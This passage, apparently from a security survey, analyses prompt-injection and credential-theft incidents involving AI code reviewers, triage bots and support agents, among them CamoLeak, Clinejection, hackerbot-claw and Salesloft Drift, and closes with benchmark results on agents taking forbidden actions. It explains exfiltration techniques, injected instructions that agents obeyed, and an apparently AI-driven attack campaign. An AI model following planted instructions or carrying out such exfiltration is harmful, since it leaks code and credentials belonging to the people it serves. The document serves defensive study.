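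Later findings suggest that the rules about who may start the agent are hard to get right. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in version 1.0.185, well after the flaw RyotaK reported. Maintainers can start the agent by putting a label on an issue. The component checked the permissions of the person who applied the label and ignored comments written after a cutoff, which was supposed to be the time the label was applied. Each check worked by itself, but the component took the cutoff from the most recent use of the same label, which might have been by someone else. A person who could apply labels but not change code could therefore move the cutoff and get a later comment in front of Claude.

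Tenable had found another flaw in the component in February 2026. An automated reply on the bug bounty platform HackerOne dismissed it as a configuration issue. After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened the report, rated the flaw low and then medium, and fixed it in version 1.0.78. Vendors and researchers often disagree about whether a leak results from the product or from the customer's settings, as Salesforce and Capsule did over PipeLeak. It is hard to blame customers entirely for a dangerous setting they copied from the vendor's own example.

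RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. He advises maintainers not to open the agent to all users, even in a workflow that seems to have no way to send data out.

### GitLab Duo and replies that load images

The agents described so far published credentials because they could write comments, issues or code on their own. An assistant that only answers an employee's questions can also leak data if the employee's browser displays its answer as a web page. ForcedLeak used this method against Salesforce in September 2025, and Omer Mayraz of Legit Security had already used it to take private source code from GitLab.

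GitLab Duo is GitLab's AI assistant, which explains code, suggests changes and reviews merge requests. In *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (May 2025), Mayraz describes how Duo followed instructions in merge request descriptions, commit messages, comments and source code. He could write these instructions so that a person looking at the page would not notice them.

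Duo can read whatever the employee asking it a question can read. An outsider can add text to a public project but cannot open the company's private ones, while an employee may be able to open both. In the demonstration, Duo read the outsider's text while answering an employee's question, fetched code from a private merge request, and put an encoded copy of it into the web address of an image.

Duo's answers can contain formatting, which GitLab's website converts into HTML, the language of web pages. The website's filter for dangerous HTML let images through. As in ForcedLeak, the employee's browser sent the stolen code to the attacker's server by trying to load the image. The employee might see only a missing or tiny picture.

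GitLab had trusted the HTML in Duo's answers as though only GitLab and the employee could influence it. Since Duo's answers depend on everything it has read, the website should have treated that HTML like a comment from a stranger. Mayraz also got Duo to recommend a malicious software package, which did not require leaking any data.

Mayraz reported the problem in February 2025. GitLab changed the website so that Duo's answers can no longer display images or forms that point to servers outside gitlab.com. Like Salesforce's later fix for ForcedLeak, this blocks a way to send data out but does not stop the assistant from following a stranger's instructions, which might still influence what Duo tells an employee about a piece of code. Tests of misleading reviews are in "How often attacks succeed in tests".

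### CamoLeak

GitHub already had a stricter version of the protection that GitLab introduced. GitHub's pages allow browsers to load images only from approved servers. When a user includes an image from elsewhere, GitHub replaces its address with a signed address on a server called Camo, which fetches the image. Camo rejects any address without a valid signature. An AI assistant cannot produce the signature, so it cannot put stolen text into a new image address and have Camo request it.

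Mayraz got around this in GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant that answers questions about repositories and pull requests. He published the attack as *CamoLeak* in October 2025, and Legit Security rated its severity at 9.6 out of 10. He had GitHub create signed addresses in advance, each for an invisible picture that stood for one character. Then he put these addresses, with instructions, in a comment in a pull request's description. GitHub doesn't display such comments, but Copilot read them.

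When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot searched the private repositories that the user could open and displayed the invisible pictures in an order that spelled out what it had found. Camo requested each picture from Mayraz's server, so he could read the text from the order of the requests. In his demonstrations, he obtained access keys and the description of an unpublished security flaw.

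Every address had a valid signature, but the signature showed only that GitHub had processed the address at some point. The order of the requests carried the information. Each character required a separate picture, so the method was better suited to stealing a key or a short passage than a whole codebase, though a key may be all an attacker needs.

GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images, and told Mayraz that the fix was in place on 14 August 2025. This makes the chat somewhat less convenient. Copilot can still read the user's private repositories, since employees want to ask about them.

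The fix could not help with agents that reply in public. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described such a risk in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that lets AI agents carry out tasks in a repository. Levi's company Noma, which also found ForcedLeak, showed that someone outside an organisation could obtain data from its private repositories by filing an issue in one of its public ones. Noma calls the attacker unauthenticated, meaning that they needed no account with the organisation, although filing an issue does require a GitHub account.

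The organisation had kept its private code in separate repositories, but an agent that works in the public repository and can also read the private ones removes that separation. Limiting the agent's token to the public repository would restore the separation, but the agent could then not answer legitimate questions that depend on the private code.

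## The Cline package compromise and other real attacks on repository bots

On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised person published a new version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. It was downloaded thousands of times before Cline withdrew it. The person used a stolen access token, and the theft very probably began with Cline's triage bot, a language model that sorted incoming bug reports. This is the best-documented real attack of the kind researchers had demonstrated against Claude Code and Gemini.

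### A triage bot that shared storage with the release process

Programmers use Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program installed from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline's maintainers added the triage bot on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, a workflow runner started Claude through Anthropic's claude-code-action and put the issue's title in the prompt. The maintainers had configured the bot to let any GitHub user start Claude and to let Claude run commands on the runner.

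The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how he tested it on a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic key. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in his issue title and installed a package containing his code. The code ran during installation, so Claude could not inspect it first.

The bot's permissions appeared to limit the damage it could do. According to Cline's own report, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), its GitHub token could read the repository and edit issues but not change code. The only other secret it could directly access was its API key for Claude.

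But the bot's triage job shared a cache with Cline's release process. A cache stores files, such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, any job that runs on a project's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. Cline's release job, which published a test version every night, loaded packages from this cache and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the triage job could leave altered packages in the cache and wait for the release job to run them.

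GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 it has deleted old entries as soon as a cache exceeds its size limit instead of once a day. An attacker could therefore flood the cache, push out the genuine entries and replace them within minutes. Khan says this change made such attacks much easier.

The credentials for the nightly version also worked for the regular one, because the two editor extension marketplaces issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and both versions belonged to the same npm package. The release job treated the cached files as safe because they came from the project's own storage, but a job that took instructions from strangers could write to that storage.

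### Unanswered reports and a token that stayed active

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, sent Cline's chief executive a direct message on 18 January and tried a final time on 7 February. He got no response apart from a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Cline later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

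On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens and that its audit had found no unauthorised releases.

The audit was right about the releases, but an exposed npm token still worked because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong one. They had then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline released a clean version at 11:23, deprecated the unauthorised one seven minutes later and revoked the right token.

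Version 2.3.0 differed from its predecessor only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). Automated systems also download npm packages, so this is not a count of people. Microsoft did observe a rise in OpenClaw installations, so the extra package reached some machines.

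Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and installing it did not start its background service. Rizwan reports that no user data was taken and that the editor extensions were unaffected. The harm was small only because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw, when the same step could have installed a program that steals passwords.

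### How far the bot's role is established

Cline's report explains how an attacker "could" have used an issue title to obtain the publishing token, but includes no log showing that this happened. Before the unauthorised release, Khan reported suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. The failures showed signs of a cache-tampering tool that he had published for research. He called the triage bot the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

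The best evidence comes from a deleted issue that the security researcher Michael Bargury recovered from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and described in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). An account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had opened the issue in Cline's repository on 28 January. The issue's title contained an instruction for Claude copied from Khan's tests and pointed to code the account controlled. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

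Khan had not yet published anything, but he had run his tests on a publicly visible copy of the repository. Bargury concludes that the attacker had probably been watching Khan's activity on GitHub. The attacker tried to exploit the bot 12 days before Khan's disclosure, while Khan's private reports went unanswered. The release came eight days after the disclosure, when Cline had already removed the bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an early account, incorrectly says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

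The public evidence is incomplete. The attacker deleted the script that the title pointed to, and Bargury could not recover it. No published log shows that Claude followed the instructions in this title, and nothing public proves that the owner of glthub-actions also published version 2.3.0. But the attempt, the tampering with the cache days later and the use of a token that the release job held fit together well, and nobody has offered another explanation. The attacker therefore certainly tried to exploit the bot and very probably succeeded.

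Bargury believes the attacker was a bug bounty hunter making a point, because the added package was harmless and the same account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic invites people to search for flaws. Even if he is right about the motive, this was a real attack, because neither Cline nor the people who installed the package had agreed to a test.

Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped release jobs from using the cache. The second change would protect the publishing credentials even if someone hijacked another bot in the same way (see "What limits the damage" for more on separating jobs). Cline also gave up long-lived npm tokens. Its release workflow now authenticates to npm each time it publishes, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget to revoke. Staff must also test that any other credential they revoke no longer works.

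### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking automated workflows in other projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. An Open Source Security Foundation advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), confirmed on 1 March that the account was breaking into projects and stealing credentials.

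It is unclear how independently the software acted. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* says the attacker used OpenClaw, and links the campaign to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique on a New Relic test repository a month earlier. That earlier attempt suggests that a person chose at least the method.

Three engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, one of the targets, retrieved the account's activity log. Their report, *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), counts 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), published by StepSecurity, is the most detailed survey of the targets. The table combines the two accounts.

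| Target | What the attacker tried to exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a directory of software | Workflow that ran code from a stranger's pull request | Token with write access stolen |
| Akri | Workflow that ran a stranger's script when anyone posted a certain comment | Attacker's command ran |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Workflow that ran a stranger's version of a setup step | Token stolen, repository taken over |
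| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Workflow that pasted a branch name into a command | Attacker's command probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Workflow that pasted a file name into a command | Harmless change on a new branch |
| RustPython | Workflow that pasted a branch name into a command | Failed because of an encoding error |
| ambient-code's platform | AI code reviewer | Claude refused |
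| Datadog's datadog-agent | AI triage bot | Claude refused |

The attacks on the first six projects exploited mistakes in their workflows and did not require persuading a model. The workflows either ran the attacker's code with the project's own credentials, which GitHub's rules for forks are meant to prevent, or treated a name the attacker had chosen as part of a command. Developers can fix the second mistake as reliably as they can fix SQL injection, by passing the name to the command as data.

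The worst damage was to Trivy, which many companies use to check their software for known flaws. The attacker used a stolen personal access token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to the OpenVSX page of Trivy's editor extension. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, removed the file and the vulnerable workflow and restored the repository.

Sharma puts the number of projects where the attacker's code ran at four, five and six in different passages. Cohen confirms three: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog's first-hand account adds a fourth. The evidence for Microsoft's project is a pause of more than two and a half minutes in a step that normally takes milliseconds, which suggests that the code ran but doesn't prove it.

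Datadog's AI code reviewer, which looks for malicious changes, raised an alert 33 seconds after the first pull request. By then the vulnerable workflow had run the attacker's command, which happened to fail. A second attempt succeeded 18 minutes later. A reviewer that detects an attack cannot stop it if another job acts on the same pull request without waiting for the verdict. Datadog's other rules limited the damage by preventing the workflow's token from changing the main branch or any published version, and the job exposed no secrets. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

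### The attempts that Claude refused

The attack on ambient-code's AI code reviewer used CLAUDE.md, a file in which a project's developers leave standing instructions for Claude. The workflow copied the contributor's version of the repository onto the runner and was set up to have Claude read that version's CLAUDE.md, so a stranger could replace the developers' instructions. Hackerbot-claw's version contained instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change to the repository and post a comment approving the pull request.

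Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the manipulation and began its review by warning the maintainers. A second pull request disguised the instructions as the project's review guidelines. Claude refused again, and advised the maintainers not to merge the change because every later session would load the same file. The review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

Sharma's account of the campaign describes two defences that held, although he counts only Claude's detection of the attack. The other was a workflow restriction that let Claude only read pull requests and issues and post comments, so it could not have changed files even if it had obeyed. Claude could still have posted the false approval, because posting comments was its job, and a maintainer who relied on that comment might have merged the malicious file.

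The maintainers, like Cline's, had let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic's component logged a warning about this setting but still ran. The project disabled the workflow after the attack.

Datadog's triage bot also runs on Claude. On 27 February, hackerbot-claw opened two issues telling the bot to ignore its instructions. In one, it told the bot to label every open issue, and in the other, to edit the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing code. The attacker had evidently studied the bot's defensive instructions, because it named several of them in the issues. Claude identified both attempts and sorted the issues as usual. Hamsen and colleagues say that a hijacked bot could not have reached sensitive secrets or changed the code.

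All four known attempts to manipulate an AI system in this campaign failed. These failures are weak evidence that such bots are safe, because the attacker asked for conspicuous vandalism and, in the issues at Datadog, openly told the bot to disregard its rules. The issue title that worked in Khan's tests contained an instruction to install a package, which programmers do every day, and presented it as a step needed to finish the task. The models also differed, so the cases do not show how much the wording affected the outcome. "How often attacks succeed in tests" covers more systematic comparisons.

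### Later campaigns

No further confirmed theft through an AI code reviewer or triage bot appears to have become public between April and the end of November 2026. Comment and Control, in April, was a demonstration. Two large, real attack campaigns hit GitHub's automated workflows in the autumn, but neither depended on manipulating a model.

*What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays findings by the security company Radware. On 1 September, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most within 43 minutes. Each contained a command hidden in an HTML comment. Aonan Guan had used the same hiding place to steer Copilot, but these commands worked only where a workflow pasted the text directly into a command line. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases but could not tell whether any code changed.

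The November campaign was far larger. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that an attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, beginning on 10 November. The attacker's program ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent out credentials. Its targets included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. The attacker already had stolen GitHub credentials, so they did not need to trick a reviewer into revealing any. Aikido, which discovered the campaign, warns that replacing the stolen keys is not enough, because the program also created new ways into victims' cloud accounts that remain open afterwards.

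## Salesloft Drift and CodeRabbit: one vendor's keys to many companies

Attackers can also get credentials without manipulating a model, by breaking into a company that sells AI support agents or AI code reviewers. One such vendor may hold working keys to thousands of organisations. In January 2025, researchers showed that they could take a key from CodeRabbit that gave access to its customers' source code. In August, attackers used keys stolen from the sales software company Salesloft to copy records from many of its customers.

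### How a website chat came to hold keys to Salesforce

Drift, which Salesloft acquired in 2024, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Visitors to the site of Cloudflare, a network and security company, could use it to contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025). The news site The Record reports that businesses typically connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to track their dealings with customers.

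A customer's administrator connects Drift to Salesforce by logging in to Salesforce and approving Drift's request for access. With this procedure, called OAuth, the customer never gives Drift a password. Instead, Salesforce issues an access token, which Drift sends with each request, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The administrator approves access once, and the connection can then keep working until somebody cancels it. Drift kept its customers' tokens in its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment.

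Salesforce checks whether a token is valid and what it permits, but not whether the request comes from Drift, unless the customer has set further restrictions. Two-factor authentication, which protected many Instagram users, does not stop a thief with a copied token, because the thief never has to log in.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, and published the findings in stages. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens.

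According to Salesloft's summary of the completed investigation, the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September, and the attackers used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub to look for secrets. The summary does not explain how they got those tokens. CyberScoop had already pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered its GitHub account. It is also unclear how they moved from GitHub to AWS. They may well have found an AWS key among the secrets they copied, since Salesloft later replaced secrets found in its code, but the summary does not confirm this.

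Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce lasted at least from 8 to 18 August. The attackers queried customers' accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. The attackers deleted the jobs they had used, but this did not affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues stress that the thefts did not result from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

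Cloudflare's timeline is the most detailed account from a victim. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days, they learned how the database was organised, how many records it contained and how much data a program could request before reaching Salesforce's limits. They returned on 16 August to count the support cases. The next day they logged in from a different IP address, started a bulk export and copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

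The researchers who attacked Agentforce had to get an agent to read records and pass them on (see "Customer records leaked through forms and emails"). The Drift attackers had a token, so they could use the bulk export that Salesforce provides for legitimate programs.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the export from Cloudflare. They notified Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare then disabled Drift's user account, removed Salesloft's software and replaced the credentials of every other service connected to its Salesforce system. It informed its customers on 2 September.

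The breach also affected customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce, although Salesloft initially said it did not. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. At the software company Elastic, the Drift Email connection exposed one email account, but the Salesforce system was unaffected. Elastic had received no notification and discovered the exposure only because it started its own investigation.

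Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens for everyone, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves had to revoke those keys one by one. On 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline, and the chat window disappeared from customers' websites until the service resumed on 16 September.

### Passwords and keys in support cases

Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted credentials. The attackers searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Support cases are likely to contain credentials because customers who cannot get something to work often paste in a log, a settings file or the key itself. Cloudflare does not ask customers for such information, but some enter it in the free text fields of its case form.

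Cloudflare searched the stolen cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which allow programs to control a customer's Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity associated with them. Cloudflare's customers had pasted the tokens into the cases, so each theft could expose companies that had no connection to Drift.

The attackers had tried to use at least one such token before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system. On 9 August, someone using the same internet address checked whether a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer was valid, and it wasn't. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from but suggests that the attackers may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

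Not every company could determine what it had lost. Salesforce told the tax software company Avalara that the logs could not be used to recreate the exact search results the attackers had seen, according to Avalara's *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift*. When it published the update, Avalara had found no customer credentials in its cases. Like Cloudflare, it said the attackers had not obtained attached files.

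Cory Michal, a vice president at AppOmni, says in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that the stolen credentials can remain dangerous long after the Drift tokens have stopped working. Salesforce could cancel the tokens it had issued, but each affected company has to find and replace any other keys that were in its records. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and an extortion demand in January 2026, and IT Brew cites a BleepingComputer report that the attackers used data from the Drift theft.

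By February 2026, Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's other products but still excluded Drift. Salesloft has since announced that it will phase out Drift and refer customers to 1mind, another seller of AI sales agents. It presented this as a commercial decision and did not mention the breach.

### Who was affected, and who did it

The best-known figure is from Google's threat intelligence group, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it was aware of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Many later reports dropped the word "potentially", although a company could be a target without losing data. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). Several were security companies, including Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain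 compromise*). Victims have good reasons to keep quiet, so 22 is certainly too low. Cloudflare also wrote of hundreds of affected organisations, and the evidence supports that estimate better than any exact number.

Google calls the attackers UNC6395, and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. Both names label a pattern of activity and don't identify anyone. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the theft to ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group. It describes the Drift breach as part of a year-long campaign that had up to 700 victims and also involved tricking Salesforce users into approving a malicious program.

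Google's researchers track that deception under a different label, UNC6040, and IT Brew writes that the Drift attackers were reportedly not part of ShinyHunters. Michal thinks there may be some overlap. BleepingComputer's unnamed sources linked ShinyHunters to the extortion of Grubhub, but a group can extort a company with data that somebody else stole. The attribution to ShinyHunters is possible but unproven, so Google's more cautious label for the Drift attackers is preferable.

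### A settings file that ran on CodeRabbit's server

CodeRabbit's AI code reviewer also runs conventional programs that check code for mistakes, including RuboCop, which checks Ruby code. Developers can store RuboCop's settings in a file in their repository, and those settings can make it load additional code, such as a project's own rules. This is reasonable when developers run RuboCop on their own code and their own computers. But CodeRabbit ran it on its own server, using settings from whichever pull request it was reviewing.

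In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025), Nils Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, describes signing up for a free trial and connecting his own private repository. He then opened a pull request containing a settings file and a short program. RuboCop loaded the program, which sent Amiet the server's environment variables. He did not need access to any other customer's project, and no other customer could have noticed or prevented the attack.

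CodeRabbit had a sandbox for programs like RuboCop but mistakenly ran RuboCop outside it, on a machine that held the company's secrets. The language model played no part in the failure. It posted a review warning that the pull request contained a critical security risk, but the server ran the code anyway. Datadog's reviewer later gave a similarly ineffective warning about hackerbot-claw.

These included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database password and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App. The private key was the most valuable, because anyone who has it can authenticate to GitHub as CodeRabbit. The holder can request a temporary token for any customer who has installed the app, with all the permissions that the customer granted. When the token expires, the holder can request another, so the tokens' short lifetime would not have stopped a thief.

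CodeRabbit's app could read and change code, issues and pull requests. According to Amiet, an attacker could have copied private repositories, rewritten a project's history or replaced its downloadable files with malware. The app did not have permission to change workflow files, so an attacker could not have created a workflow that revealed a project's other secrets. They could still have looked for a flawed existing workflow and exploited it by changing the project's code.

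### How many repositories the key opened

Amiet's title refers to write access to one million repositories. He took the number from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised that many repositories "in review". He acknowledges that the total probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key did not give access to. He also obtained a GitLab token but does not report testing what it gave access to.

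A firmer figure is that customers had installed the GitHub App more than 80,000 times when Amiet wrote his report in August 2025. The number would have been lower in January, when he had the key. Each installation can cover one repository or all the repositories in an organisation, so the key probably gave access to at least tens of thousands of repositories, and possibly several hundred thousand, but nobody has published a count.

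Amiet looked up only a couple of installations to confirm that the key worked, and listed the private repositories of CodeRabbit itself, which uses its own product. He stopped there to avoid disrupting a live service.

### CodeRabbit's response, and whether anyone else got in

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit switched RuboCop off within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within 12, according to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), written by its chief executive. Amiet confirms the company reacted the same day and says it told him on 30 January that the flaw was fixed. CodeRabbit also checked its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks to prevent engineers from repeating the mistake.

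CodeRabbit says its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or gained any other unauthorised access. In the subheading of its statement, the company makes the stronger claim that "no customer data was accessed". The significance of the lack of evidence depends on how thoroughly the company could search, and it does not specify which logs it examined or how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox. No independent investigator has published a check of the findings. At Salesloft, by contrast, Mandiant examined the company's systems, and customers found traces of the thieves in their own Salesforce logs.

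There are some reasons to believe CodeRabbit. The company replaced the key quickly, so any copy would have stopped working that day. An attacker who used the key to spread malware through popular projects would probably have attracted attention, and no such attack has come to light. Someone who only copied a few private repositories might have gone unnoticed, however. Exploitation before January 2025 seems unlikely, but the published evidence does not rule it out.

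In September 2025, CodeRabbit described its design. Each review runs in a separate sandbox whose only secret is a short-lived token for the repository under review. According to *Our security posture* (2025), an attacker who broke in would find "nothing of value". That is an exaggeration, because the sandbox also contains the customer's code. An outsider's pull request could still expose the repository it was sent to, but no longer everyone else's. The tools can also connect to the internet when required, although Amiet had recommended allowing only approved destinations. CodeRabbit still needs the private key to request its customers' tokens, but now keeps it away from programs that process strangers' files. The section "What limits the damage" discusses narrow, short-lived tokens further.

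### The same weakness at other vendors

Amiet had earlier found similar flaws in Qodo Merge, a competing AI code reviewer. After he gave a talk about them in December 2024, a listener suggested that he examine CodeRabbit. Amiet (2026) reports in *How We Exploited Qodo* that he ran code on the server behind Qodo's GitHub App and obtained an AWS key with administrator permissions. As with CodeRabbit, an attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories. Qodo wrote in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that it had repaired a flaw that allowed outsiders to run code and had found no indication that anyone had exploited it. Amiet wrote in August 2025 that other vendors he had contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

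Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes further thefts from Salesforce customers. In late October 2025, attackers broke into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. They stole its customers' tokens and used them against an undisclosed number of organisations.

In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that they used a credential Klue had created for a prototype and never deleted after abandoning the project. They added code to Klue's servers that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. Klue removed the code and warned its customers on 13 June, but did not specify which were affected. Three days later, employees of the security company Huntress received extortion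 emails.

SC Media attributes the Klue theft to ShinyHunters as well. Huntress instead blames a group called Icarus, because the contact details in the extortion emails matched those on the group's website. Huntress has its own evidence, which is another reason to be careful about attributing all these thefts to ShinyHunters.

Neither Gainsight nor Klue is mainly an AI support agent or AI code reviewer. The danger comes from storing many customers' tokens in one place, and it would have existed even if Drift's chat window had followed a fixed script. AI products increase the danger because they are more useful when they can read more systems, which gives customers a reason to approve more connections.

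A central vendor can also shut off stolen access for all its customers quickly. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel every Drift token for Salesforce in one operation, and CodeRabbit invalidated the stolen key for all its customers in three hours. But a vendor can respond only once it knows about the break-in. CodeRabbit learned of the problem from the researcher who found it, while Salesloft noticed only after the attackers had been exporting data for more than a week.

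### What each customer could have limited alone

Customers could not have secured Salesloft's GitHub account or run RuboCop in a sandbox, but they could control what a stolen key gave access to. Salesforce customers had more of this control than CodeRabbit customers did.

The most effective defense on record was to restrict where the Drift token could be used. Okta, which sells login software, was also a Drift customer. The attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system but failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved internet addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. Drift's own requests came from a known set of addresses, so other customers could in principle have done the same. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that many companies don't restrict tokens this way because the setup takes a lot of work and requires help from every vendor.

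This measure would have been less reliable at CodeRabbit. Amiet's code ran on the company's own server, so an attacker might have been able to send requests from an approved address.

Customers could also have given the Drift connection fewer permissions. In the recorded thefts, the attackers copied data without altering customers' records, so read access was enough to cause the damage. A chat agent that registers new sales contacts has no obvious need to read years of support cases. One that answers questions about existing cases would need to read some of them, but would hardly need permission to export them all at once. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside applications only the permissions they need and not connecting them through an administrator's account.

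CodeRabbit's customers had to accept the app's permissions as a whole, but they could choose which repositories to connect, so a company could have protected its most sensitive code by not connecting it. For the connected repositories, customers could have required a person to approve every change to the main branch, which would have made it harder to insert malicious code with the stolen key. Datadog's branch rules limited hackerbot-claw in a similar way. Such rules do not stop someone from copying private code, and they do not necessarily protect the files that users download.

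Some companies escaped the worst of the Drift breach because Drift had less access to their data. Sophos (2025) had never connected its Drift chat directly to Salesforce, and its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Companies that needed the connection could have removed passwords and keys from old support cases. The attackers would still have obtained customers' names and telephone numbers, but not the credentials they were mainly looking for.

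## How often attacks succeed in tests

An attacker who goes through the model has to get it to comply, and may fail. The thieves who copied records through Drift avoided this step because they had valid tokens. Researchers and AI companies measure how often attacks through the model succeed by attacking agents in simulated shops, browsers and code repositories. The published rates range from zero to well over 90 percent. Much of the variation comes from what the testers counted as a success, how hard the attacker tried and how many attempts the attacker had.

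### Customers who argue with the rules

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is the test that most resembles a support desk. It simulates a shop whose agent has a written policy, 33 tools and a database of customers and orders. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, plays a customer who cannot see the policy or the tools. In each of 17 scenarios, the customer asks for something the policy expressly forbids, such as a refund to a new gift card, and adapts the request to the agent's replies. Each scenario has nine versions with different names and orders, which makes 153 attacks on each model tested.

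The researchers judge the agent mainly by what happens in the database. Once the customer has run out of arguments, they ask for something the policy does allow, if the scenario offers it, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent fails if it does something forbidden, but also if it never completes the permitted request. The headline failure rate therefore mixes fraud with poor service. An appendix separates the two:

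| Model | All failures | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Permitted request left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 23.5% |

For a company worried about stolen money or accounts, the relevant results are the forbidden and unauthorised actions. Claude Opus 4.8 took such an action in nine of 149 scored attacks. The three models from 2026, at the top of the table, did so at most about half as often as the three from 2025. Age may not be the only reason, because the newer three are commercial products, while the older three are models that anyone can download and run.

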